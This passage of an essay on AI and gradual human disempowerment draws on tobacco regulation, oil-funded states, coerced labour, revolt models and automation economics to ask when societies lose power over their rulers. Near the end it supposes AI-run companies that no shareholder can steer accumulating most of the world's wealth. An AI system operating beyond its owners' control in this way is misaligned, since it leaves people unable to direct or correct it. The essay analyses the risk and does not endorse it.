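Applying the model to a whole society is an even bigger step. An average skill of 0.162 could mean that everyone is nearly helpless, or that one person in six is fully competent and could teach the rest. People may also use the time AI saves them to learn another skill. In a version of the model with two skills, this learning helps only while AI is weak at one of them, and both skills collapse once AI is good at both.

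More importantly, people can have influence without skill. Few people can make a shoe, but shoemakers still respond to what customers buy. Responsiveness depends most on the skills people need to check, refuse or replace the machines that govern them, and Park and colleagues did not measure those skills. Their model clearly illustrates how a society could have two basins, but it doesn't show when a real society would cross from one to the other.

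### Tobacco, a long but temporary failure

The American tobacco industry is an example of a failure that lasted for decades but eventually ended. According to ABC News' *The rise and fall of America's deadly love affair with the cigarette* (2026), nearly half of American adults smoked by the 1950s. Two surgeons had published evidence of a link with lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed it in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that in 1954 the heads of the largest tobacco companies set up a research committee to spread doubt about the danger. Cigarette consumption fell by 6% that year but rose again afterward, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*.

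To someone watching in 1960, this would have looked like a stable state returning after a shock. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* reports that injured smokers began to sue in 1954, and that for over 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case. The companies also offered voluntary restrictions in place of laws. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document that shows the companies knew such agreements did not work and promoted them to prevent binding rules.

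But the tobacco companies never controlled everything that could correct them. They could pay to spread doubt about the harms of smoking, but they could not stop the US surgeon general from reporting in 1964 that smoking causes illness and death. *How society treats smoking* finds that official reports had little direct effect in Washington, where a plan to curb smoking in workplaces failed as late as the Clinton presidency. But the reports gave citizens arguments to use with local authorities, and smoke-free laws spread from place to place over decades. Minnesota began requiring designated smoking areas in public spaces in 1975.

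The companies' secrets came out through a leak and the courts. In 1994 someone passed a few thousand internal documents to a tobacco researcher, as Smith and McDaniel recount in *The Policy Dystopia Model* (2016). A Minnesota lawsuit that began the same year forced the industry to publish millions of pages. State governments had their own reason to act because they were paying for smokers' medical care. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, although *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the deal much weaker than an earlier one the Senate defeated.

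ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) reports that 42% of US adults smoked in the mid-1960s and 9% did in 2025. It attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes. If the share had fallen at a constant percentage rate, it would have halved about every 27 years. A temporary failure can still be severe. Cigarettes have contributed to tens of millions of American deaths.

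The tobacco industry still has influence. Federal regulators received nearly 250,000 comments on proposed rules that included a ban on menthol cigarettes. Rutgers University's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* reports that over 90% were form letters and that nearly half of those letters contained industry material. The federal government has also closed its main office on smoking and health.

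Correction is harder when the state sells the tobacco. China's state-owned tobacco company brought in about $186 billion in taxes and profit in 2021, according to *A call to ban the sale of tobacco products*. More than 40 countries have a tobacco monopoly, and citizens who sue one are in effect suing their own government.

Tobacco is an encouraging example partly because we already know how it turned out. The companies also depended on customers who could quit, however hard that was. A system that needs neither customers nor taxpayers would not have this weakness.

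### A checklist

Three questions help to tell a stable state from a temporary failure while it is still going on.

1. **Which channels still work?** A channel counts if using it would change an outcome, and it is worth more if the system in question does not control it. In the tobacco case, these channels included local governments, courts, independent researchers and the customers themselves. A court that exists but could never rule against the government does not count.

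2. **How quickly does the system recover, and to which state?** If the old behaviour returns soon after every reform, the bad state is probably stable. If people take longer to regain lost ground after each setback, a good state may be close to tipping. One failed reform is weak evidence, as the brief fall in smoking in 1954 shows.

3. **Are the means of correction themselves decaying?** What matters is how fast they decay compared with how long correction takes. The tobacco industry's files came out about forty years after the first lawsuit. If the number of lawyers, researchers and officials able to take on such a case had halved every ten years, only a sixteenth of them would have been left by then.

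## States that do not need their citizens

If governments respond to citizens mainly because they need their taxes, work and obedience, a government that gets its money and security elsewhere has little reason to respond. Nobody has yet observed a government that could manage entirely without people. But oil has given several governments a large income that very few of their citizens help to produce, and political scientists have argued for decades about how this income affects politics.

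### The rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes on its citizens. In seven countries of the Middle East and North Africa, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes three ways in which such income could keep a government from becoming democratic.

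In the "rentier effect", a government with oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may not insist on a say in how the government spends. The government can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and keep merchants and other groups too dependent on it to become rivals. In the "repression effect", it spends oil money on soldiers and police. In the "modernization effect", a country can get rich from oil without many people going to university or taking up specialised work, so fewer of them gain the skills and bargaining power that help people to organise.

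Citizens with cheap petrol and government jobs may be satisfied with their rulers, while citizens living under repression may want new rulers as much as anyone would. In both cases, the government has less reason to act when citizens change their minds.

The idea that taxation leads to representation comes from the history of early modern England and France, where rulers had to bargain with the people they wanted to tax. It may not apply everywhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had made people demand accountable government. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but the revolts did not turn into pressure for democracy.

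### Oil and democracy since 1800

Ross tested the argument using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score on a 0–10 scale of democracy five years later. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the country's earlier score. By his estimate, oil would lower the score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in the mid-1990s.

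Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually pays the state little. The effect was much larger in poor countries. The model predicts that a country of 20 million people that found an oil field earning $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points if its initial income were $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

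The evidence on why this happens is weaker. Ross's estimate of oil's effect shrank by 17% when he adjusted for how much revenue came from personal and corporate taxes, by 7% for government consumption, and by 6% for military spending. The factors he measured therefore left most of the association unexplained. Democracy scores also measure responsiveness only indirectly, since they record institutions such as competitive elections.

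A bigger problem is that Ross mostly compared countries with one another, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil had no statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison in their 2011 reappraisal, using data going back to 1800. They looked at whether 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals became less democratic as their resource income grew. Eight did, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed neither pattern. Across the whole data set, they found no evidence that resource wealth made countries less democratic.

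Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that the effect exists but is recent. They point out that no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

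From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Haber and Menaldo compared oil countries with their own past, and oil looked harmless because many of these countries had become more democratic, though more slowly than countries without oil.

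This is better evidence for the premise than a simple correlation, because countries had oil both before and after the change, but the money went to different recipients. However, many other things happened around 1980, and Andersen and Ross admit that they lack the data on nationalisation to prove their explanation. The size of the effect also depends on which year they choose for the break. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by one point over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. They estimate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

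Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, raise a different objection, that statistical studies include only countries that exist. On the Arabian Peninsula, oil helped to decide which small monarchies became independent states, so the data include oil-rich autocracies but not the oil-poor ones that might have become states. After correcting for this, they find that oil has a negligible effect on the survival of autocracies. Ross had already seen his own estimate for oil fall by about 60% when he allowed for other differences between the peninsula and the rest of the world, although it remained statistically significant.

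### When the oil declines

If oil income makes governments less responsive, losing it should make them more so. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 points in the larger producers among them.

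Government revenue began to fall about a year after oil production peaked. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while repression did not increase. Political turmoil can also cut oil production, but democracy scores showed no unusual movement in the ten years before the peak, so politics is less likely to have caused the decline. The figure for larger producers is based on only six countries. Even after the peak, oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

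This is probably the most useful of the studies on permanence. It suggests that unresponsive oil states depend on a continuing flow of money and that many of them open up when the flow shrinks, so they are not in an absorbing state.

Research on single countries suggests that existing institutions also matter. Brazil distributes offshore oil royalties among municipalities almost at random, and *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. Guyana recently made a huge oil discovery, but *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) concludes that oil has not transformed politics there in the way the theory predicts. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) adds that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise,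 and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Schmoll and Swenson note in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Most plausibly, oil has helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, though the size of the effect is uncertain and perhaps modest. The evidence that oil turns working democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

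### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the standard example of a country that got rich from oil and kept a responsive government. It has put its oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press, so voters could already remove their government when the oil money arrived. This seems to be a general pattern. *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

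However, Norway's government has always depended on Norwegians for money. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most of the rest depends on people who work, shop and run companies. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a windfall without becoming unresponsive, but not whether it would stay responsive after its citizens had become economically unnecessary.

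Autocracies with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Of every thousand children born in Oman, 159 died young in 1971 and 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the number fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

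Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of losing power. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to replace them, and they tried to reduce its support by providing schools and clinics. Comparing many countries, Eibl and Hertog found that over the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that faced one than in those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, nor did threats to governments without oil. Rulers without oil had less money to spare and were more likely to respond with force alone.

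A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still spend money on them if they are dangerous, but this gives them little control over the government. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers prefer welfare to elections because welfare lets them keep control of policy. People who receive good schools instead of a vote cannot decide what else the government does.

### Rulers who needed workers and coerced them

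Many rulers depended heavily on ordinary people's work and still enslaved them or tied them to the land. If needing workers made rulers responsive, these rulers should have treated them well, especially when workers were scarce.

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed that a shortage of labor could cause serfdom. Where free land is plentiful, a peasant can start a farm and keep the whole harvest, so nobody will work for a landlord for less. Landlords who do no farm work can then live off peasants only by stopping them from leaving. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners could exist together, but never all three. His starting point was Russia, where long wars led the state to give land to its soldiers, who needed peasants to farm it.

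The history of Western Europe seems to contradict Domar. The Black Death made workers scarce there around 1350, and serfdom declined. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports the argument of several economic historians that scarcity gave peasants better alternatives, because vacant farms needed tenants. Domar acknowledged that his model could not predict serfdom without information about politics. Because scarce workers are valuable, a landlord has reason both to pay them more and to force them to stay. His choice depends on whether they can escape and whether the government will help him catch them.

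The American South shows that a formal change in rights can achieve little when the powerful still want the same labour. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and gave Black men the vote in 1870, but the planters kept most of the land. Over the following decades, white southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and laws made it hard for farm workers to leave an employer. The region's low-wage plantation economy lasted into the mid-twentieth century.

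*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how an elite can keep its power after a democratic reform. It distinguishes *de jure* power, which comes from laws such as voting rights, from *de facto* power, which comes from money, organisation or force. When citizens gain the vote, the elite has more reason to invest in *de facto* power, and this investment may partly or fully cancel the reform's effect.

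A small elite has an advantage in this contest. Suppose a labour law decides whether ten planters or ten thousand workers get $1 million a year. Each planter stands to lose $100,000 a year and will spend thousands on bribes or hired men to keep it, while each worker stands to gain only $100, so most will leave the fight to somebody else. If the planters spend enough, elections continue as an explicit channel for citizens' preferences but have little effect on economic policy, which goes on favouring the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a "captured democracy".

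The end of this arrangement complicates the view that being needed protects people. Millions of Black southerners moved north, machines took over cotton picking, and in 1965 the federal government began to enforce Black voting rights. By then, planters needed field workers much less than they had in 1900. Protest, court cases and national politics did most to bring about the change, but the falling need for labour may have helped by giving planters less reason to resist. Rulers who no longer need people have less reason to hold them captive, as well as less reason to listen to them.

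A ruler's need for people gives them influence only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Peasants who could move to another farm had this power, and so do workers who can strike. A slave's work was very valuable, but the slave could not withhold it without facing violence. When AI replaces workers who are free to leave, they lose the leverage they had from being able to withhold their work.

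### The price of preventing a revolt

People can also threaten to overthrow the government. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this threat to explain why elites share income and political rights. In Ova's summary of the idea in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires.

In a simplified example, a ruler controls a country's entire output. A revolt by the citizens would succeed with probability 0.3 and destroy 40% of output. If the citizens win, they take the remaining 60%, and if they lose, they get nothing. A revolt is then worth 0.3 × 60% = 18% of output to them on average, so the ruler must offer them at least 18% to prevent one. The citizens' influence depends on their chance of winning and on how much output would survive the fighting.

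| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Output left after it | Smallest share the ruler must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 1.2% |

The last row could describe a country with very good surveillance and loyal security forces. The middle row could describe one where the economy runs on machines that only the ruler's staff can operate, so a crowd that overthrew the ruler would gain very little.

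A smaller share can still make people richer. If automation also multiplied output by 20, 1.2% of the new output would be a third more than 18% of the old output. The citizens would have more money, but the ruler could take back almost all of it with little risk.

The example makes the citizens stronger than they usually are. It assumes that they all act together, that they lose only the ruler's offer if they fail, and that everyone knows the odds. In reality, people risk prison or death, and each would prefer the others to go first. Many hide their opposition, so it is hard to tell how much support a revolt would have.

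Even a ruler who is willing to pay has trouble making a believable promise, because the threat of revolt is temporary. Ova estimates in a theoretical model that people are ready to revolt for roughly four to nine years after a sharp fall in living standards, before they get used to it. A ruler who promises a generous share forever has an incentive to cut it once the danger has passed, and the citizens know this.

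Suppose a revolt has a 0.3 chance of success this year and a 0.02 chance in each of the following nine. A successful revolt would give the citizens 60% of normal output in all ten years, so revolting now is worth 0.3 × 60% × 10, or 1.8 years of output. If they accept the ruler's offer, they can count on only 1.2% in each of the nine later years, about 0.11 years of output in total. To make up the difference, the ruler would have to pay them about 1.7 years of output this year, which is impossible even if the ruler hands over everything.

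The ruler needs to give citizens a concession that will still have force after the protests end. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why nineteenth-century elites extended the vote. The vote transfers power as well as money, and elections are harder for a government to cancel than subsidies. But the vote is a good guarantee only if the ruler would suffer for taking it away. The American South shows that an elite can make a right ineffective when the people who hold it cannot defend it.

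### Weak, despotic and inclusive states

In 2017, Acemoglu and Robinson modeled where this kind of contest leads. In their model, the state and society each invest in becoming stronger, and the outcome depends on how strong each is at the start. If society starts far ahead, it keeps the state too weak to do much good or harm. If the state starts far ahead, citizens find it pointless to compete, and the state becomes despotic. If the two are fairly evenly matched, each has to keep investing to avoid falling behind, and both become strong, an outcome they call an inclusive state.

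Each outcome has its own basin of attraction. A technology that suddenly strengthened the state could move a country from the inclusive basin to the despotic one. The country would not necessarily return if citizens later acquired the same technology, because they might have stopped organising by then.

Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction*, use simpler equations that give a different answer:

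dL/dτ = L(1 − L − aS)

dS/dτ = ρS(1 − S − bL)

L is the power of the state and S the power of society, both between 0 and 1, and τ is time. The parameter a measures how strongly society holds back the state, b measures how strongly the state holds back society, and ρ sets how fast society adjusts. When a and b are both below 1, state and society settle at the same balance wherever they start. As a and b approach 1, this balance recovers more slowly after a disturbance, and Kavadar and colleagues use this slowing to explain why inclusive states are fragile.

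With a and b both at 0.5, the state and society each end up with a power of 0.67. If new policing technology raised b to 0.9, society's power would fall to 0.18 and the state's would rise to 0.91. At b = 1, society would lose all its power in the long run. But if b later returned to 0.5, society would recover as long as it still had some power.

Both models allow a despotic state, but only in Acemoglu and Robinson's is it hard to reverse after its original cause has gone. Kavadar and colleagues rule out a second stable state by assumption, since the same equations produce two rival stable states when a and b are both above 1. We can't tell from either model which description fits a real country. The difference matters for AI because people could undo the damage by regulating the technology in Kavadar and colleagues' model, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's they would also have to rebuild their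 ability to organise.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the theory of rentier states to AI in April 2025. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power through votes or unrest. If AI does nearly all the work, the first reason disappears. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, much as Kuwait lives on oil, and would lose the incentive to pay for schools, roads and welfare. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

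A preference for human workers, often cited as a reason some jobs will survive, only protects a job if somebody pays for it. Most parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but a government that will never collect income tax from the pupils has no financial reason to fund the school, and parents without wages cannot fund it themselves.

The argument is right about the financial incentive, but that incentive alone does not determine what governments would do. Democracies already spend a great deal on people who will never pay it back, such as pensioners and people too disabled to work. Pensioners get this money partly because they vote and partly because everyone hopes to grow old. But the money comes from a working majority that also votes and could strike. No democracy has had to keep up this spending when almost nobody in the country was economically useful.

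Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. If this share rose towards the share that oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia, they would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. This warning sign is reasonable but imprecise, because a company that pays high taxes may still depend on human workers and customers. The share of revenue that would remain if people stopped working would be a better measure, though much harder to calculate.

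They also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people, as it seems to have done in Oman. Rulers who buy off a rebellion can return to repression later, and AI could help them detect threats early and defeat them. By contrast, Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last, because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. But this protection also weakens once the ruler no longer fears the opposition. Drago and Laine conclude that autocracies with such AI will suffer the curse and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid it.

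### Security forces without soldiers

Even the richest oil state needs people to enforce its orders. Andersen and colleagues describe how oil governments spend heavily to buy the loyalty of their armed forces, but a ruler who has to buy loyalty can lose it. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied after orders to fire on crowds. The tsar abdicated within days because much of the army had stopped obeying, not because the crowds had become stronger than the army.

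Automated drones, surveillance and police robots could remove this weakness. Machines have no relatives in the crowd, and they do not wait to see which side others will take. This is how the chance of success in the revolt example could fall from 0.3 to 0.02. The change could come well before full automation, because a ruler who can hold the capital with machines no longer needs every regiment to be loyal.

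The ruler would still depend on whoever builds, updates and supplies the machines. These people might refuse an order or sell their loyalty to a rival, and a foreign supplier could cut off spare parts. But they would be few, and a ruler can pay and watch a few thousand people far more easily than a million soldiers. Power concentrated in a few people is therefore more likely than a government that answers to nobody. Having fewer people to win over could also make it easier for a plotter to stage a coup.

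All the oil states in these studies had human soldiers, so none is a direct precedent for a state that does not need them and whose citizens have therefore lost their last implicit channel of influence. The forecast comes instead from the theory of revolt, which at least makes a clear prediction.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Like oil, advanced AI needs a lot of capital and could bring in large profits with few workers. A few companies would control much of the supply, and a government could tax them more easily than millions of households. These similarities make rentier states a sensible place to look for evidence.

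In other ways the effect of AI could be worse. Oil replaces people as a source of government revenue, but it does not replace them as soldiers, nurses or judges. AI could replace them in all these roles at once. Oil also runs out, and the evidence on declining producers suggests that governments become more responsive when it does. Countries that expect to run out have a reason to develop their people's skills in advance. AI systems are more likely to keep improving, which would remove both the decline that makes governments more responsive and the reason to prepare for it.

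But some of the differences between AI and oil favour citizens. Most oil money in the 1970s went to governments that were already authoritarian, while some of the leading AI companies are in long-established democracies. Research on Norway and other oil discoveries suggests that it matters whether democracy was established before the money arrived. People can also use AI themselves to check government accounts or to organise, which they could not do with oil. It is unclear how much this would help against a state with much more computing power.

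Oil exporters also sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it would be less clear who would buy what the machines produced, and without enough buyers, governments might have less profit to tax than they hoped.

Finally, a government can rely on money from AI only if it can collect it. Andersen and Ross found little sign of a resource curse while foreign companies kept most of the oil profits. AI companies may also keep their profits from governments, or use them to influence policy. Most countries have no leading AI company, so automation could reduce their income tax revenue without providing much to replace it. Their governments would still need their citizens, even though those citizens could contribute less.

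## Economies that can grow without human workers or buyers

A government can support itself on the output of machines only if its economy can run without people. Economies now need people to do most of the work and buy most of the goods, and these two roles give people much of their influence over what gets made.

### How markets transmit preferences

A market responds to people in proportion to what they spend. Suppose a country's workers earn 60% of its income, spend all of it, and move a tenth of their spending from beef to vegetables. Vegetable growers sell more, beef farmers sell less, and before long land, lorries and shelf space worth about 6% of the economy have changed use without any political decision. If workers received only 5% of the income and had no other money, the same change in their spending would shift 0.5% of the economy.

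Workers also influence production by turning down jobs. Employers usually have to pay more for dirty or dangerous work, which gives them a reason to make it cleaner and safer. Robots don't turn down jobs, so an employer can leave a warehouse full of them dark and unheated.

Consumer spending was about 68% of US GDP in 2024, close to the 70% that Kulveit and colleagues give. Their figure of 60% for labour's share depends on what counts as labour income. Employees' wages and benefits came to a little over half of GDP, and the total gets close to 60% only with an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Some of people's buying power already comes from sources other than wages, such as pensions, government benefits, dividends and borrowing.

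*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes labour's share of income as declining in industrialised countries, while *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) treats a roughly constant share as one of the basic facts of modern growth. Both descriptions are fair, because the share has fallen by a few percentage points over several decades, which is small compared with a fall to zero.

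Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) relates both to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between people and AI when their relative cost changes. More AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. In the paper's baseline case, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, and cuts labour's share by about 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%. Workers in such an economy might not object to their shrinking share, because their wages would still rise slightly.

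AI's economic effects could also be modest in the near future. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030, and in the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth.

### Who would buy what the machines make?

A common objection is that automation must limit itself, because if every company replaces its workers to save on wages, customers will have no money to buy what the companies sell.

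Households account for only part of an economy's demand, since companies buy equipment and governments buy weapons and roads. In China, household consumption is only about 40% of GDP. A mine could buy robots from a factory that buys chips, the chipmaker could buy electricity, and the power company could buy metal from the mine. These purchases are demand just as a family's grocery purchases are, and an AI system that runs one of these companies can place its orders.

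Trammell and Korinek describe the simplest version of an economy that grows this way:

Y = AK + BL

Suppose machines and workers can each do any job, and machines can build more machines. Output then grows exponentially, even if the number of machines that one machine can build in a year never increases. If workers produce 60 units and machines 40, and the machines' output grows by 10% a year, the workers' share of output falls to 12% after 25 years and 1.3% after 50, although they still earn 60 units.

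The objection does identify a problem for the transition. If wages collapsed before investment and public spending had grown enough to replace them, companies would be left with unsold goods and would put off buying more machines. But this slump would only delay automation, not limit it permanently.

Investors usually build a factory because they expect people to buy its products or goods made with them. An economy that sells little to consumers could keep growing for other reasons, such as a government's wish for military strength, an owner's wish for power, or an instruction to an AI system to make a company as large as possible. Someone's preferences may still direct such an economy, but production would no longer depend on what ordinary consumers want.

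People might also still be needed to make consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can build machines but consumer goods still require human work, consumption could grow rapidly while labour's share of the consumer sector stays constant. This result depends on an exact balance between the two inputs, and they conclude instead that machines able to drive rapid growth would probably push labour's share towards zero.

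### Wages after full automation

Total wages equal labour's share of output multiplied by output, so they can rise or fall when the share collapses and output grows enormously. If machines differ even slightly from workers in what they do well, plentiful machines make human work more valuable. But if a company earns more by spending its next million dollars on robots than on tools for its staff, the staff end up with less equipment and become less productive, and their wages fall unless technology improves fast enough to compensate.

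In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gives an upper limit for wages. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Nobody would then pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero, and he expects the average wage to exceed today's, but wages stop rising with GDP. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

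Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, which does not have to expand for the economy to keep growing. In his account, computers end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. His examples of bottleneck work include decision-making, policing and national security, and his examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and judicial work. If he is right, people could keep many jobs and still lose the ones that gave them power over a government.

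His result describes the long run, which his own figures suggest could be some way off. He cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all those computers. In his model, labour's share can't exceed people's share of all computing, which is still nearly 100% by this measure. Labour's share could fall much sooner if replacing a worker takes far less computing than imitating a whole brain.

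Some demand for human workers may survive because customers want a human being. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that this could apply to childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. They also note that spending on horses has not approached zero since cars arrived. But that spending comes from people who like riding and can afford it, and jobs that depend on customers with money to spare cannot be the original source of everyone's buying power.

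### When automation pays for itself

Workers also matter to the economy as savers. Their pension contributions and bank deposits help pay for factories and data centres, which gives investors another reason to need people with wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without this money, a point they call breakaway.

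Their model has three inputs. K is physical capital, such as buildings and equipment, L is human labour, and Λ is artificial labour. Artificial labour does the work of people but, like a machine, it can be property and its owners can build more of it. The inputs combine as follows:

Y = K^α × M^(1−α)

M = [(1 − β)a^θ L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- M is the combined contribution of human and artificial labour.
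- α is the share of income that goes to physical capital.
- β is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs.
- a^θ is the amount by which AI makes people more productive in the remaining tasks.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily artificial labour replaces people.

Edhan and Hellman then calculate a surplus, B:

B = saving from capital income + saving from artificial labour's income − required investment

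The required investment pays for replacing what wears out and for automating more tasks at a set minimum pace. Breakaway occurs when B is above zero.

Suppose output is 100, of which physical capital earns 35 and labour, human or artificial, earns 65. The owners of capital and artificial labour save 40% of their income, and continued automation requires an investment of 30.

| | Artificial labour earns half of labour income | Artificial labour earns 80% of labour income |
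|---|---|---|
| Income from physical capital | 35 | 35 |
| Income from artificial labour | 32.5 | 52 |
| Human wages | 32.5 | 13 |
| Owners' saving | 27 | 34.8 |
| Required investment | 30 | 30 |
| Surplus B | −3 | +4.8 |

In the first case, the programme needs 3 units of workers' savings, or about 9% of their wages. In the second it needs none. Workers' savings stop being necessary once artificial labour earns about 62% of labour income. Output is 100 in both cases, so breakaway doesn't require higher output. In the second case, the owners' saving would still cover the investment if output fell to about 86. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway while lowering its output, if it moves enough income to the owners of artificial labour.

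Breakaway does not always last. It persists only if, whenever B has shrunk to zero, the economy's next movement does not push it lower:

dB/dt ≥ 0 whenever B = 0

If the stocks of capital and artificial labour stay constant, this means that automating a few more tasks must bring in enough new saving to cover the higher cost of the next step. At a constant pace of automation, that cost is proportional to 1 / (1 − β), so it is five times as high when 90% of tasks are automated as when 50% are. An economy could therefore reach breakaway and lose it again near full automation. Edhan and Hellman avoid this by making the reasonable assumption that the required pace can slow as automation nears completion.

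Equipment that wears out quickly also raises the required investment. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) lists the speed of wear among the factors that matter in forecasts of labour's share and inequality. If faster wear raised the required investment from 30 to 36 in the second case above, the surplus of 4.8 would become a shortfall of 1.2.

In the model, employment figures could also be a late warning, because a job disappears only when artificial labour can do all of its core tasks. If every job had ten such tasks, spread at random, 65% of jobs would still employ people when AI did 90% of all tasks, but only about 10% would when it did 99%. Average pay in the surviving jobs might hold steady or rise even as total wages fell.

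Investors might also stop relying on workers' savings while those savings are still worth having. Edhan and Hellman find that an investor who expects wages to shrink may start reducing this reliance early if outside money carries extra costs.

Permanence is built into the model's main version, where β can rise but never fall, so the model isn't evidence that automation can't be reversed. It also leaves out how people might respond politically. Edhan and Hellman describe another 2026 model, by Caballero, in which rising capital income, the saving habits of the wealthy and high asset prices can support one another in a lasting high-capital economy. This mutual support makes it closer to an economic basin of attraction.

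### Independence from workers and from owners

An economy that has reached breakaway still depends on its owners' decisions. In the model, the owners of artificial labour save 40% of what they earn. If they spent more and saved only 30%, saving in the second case would fall from 34.8 to 26.1, leaving the programme 3.9 units short and halting further automation.

Breakaway therefore ends the economy's financial need for workers but leaves its owners in charge. If there are few owners, the result is power concentration. The economy would stop responding to anyone only if the owners also lost control of their property, or if most wealth came to belong to something other than people.

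That could happen gradually, through different rates of growth. Suppose people direct 90% of the world's wealth and their part grows by 5% a year. The other 10%, perhaps held by AI-run companies that no shareholder can really steer, grows by 15%. The two parts are equal after about 24 years:

90 × 1.05^t = 10 × 1.15^t

t = ln 9 / ln(1.15 / 1.05) ≈ 24

By then, people are more than three times as rich as when they started. After 50 years they are more than eleven times as rich, but they direct only about 9% of all wealth, even though no one has taken anything from them.

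The outcome depends almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates. If the rates were 5% and 6%, the two shares would take about 232 years to become equal. If the rates were the same, people would keep their 90% permanently. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* presents the argument that once everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, so existing shares of wealth stay roughly fixed.

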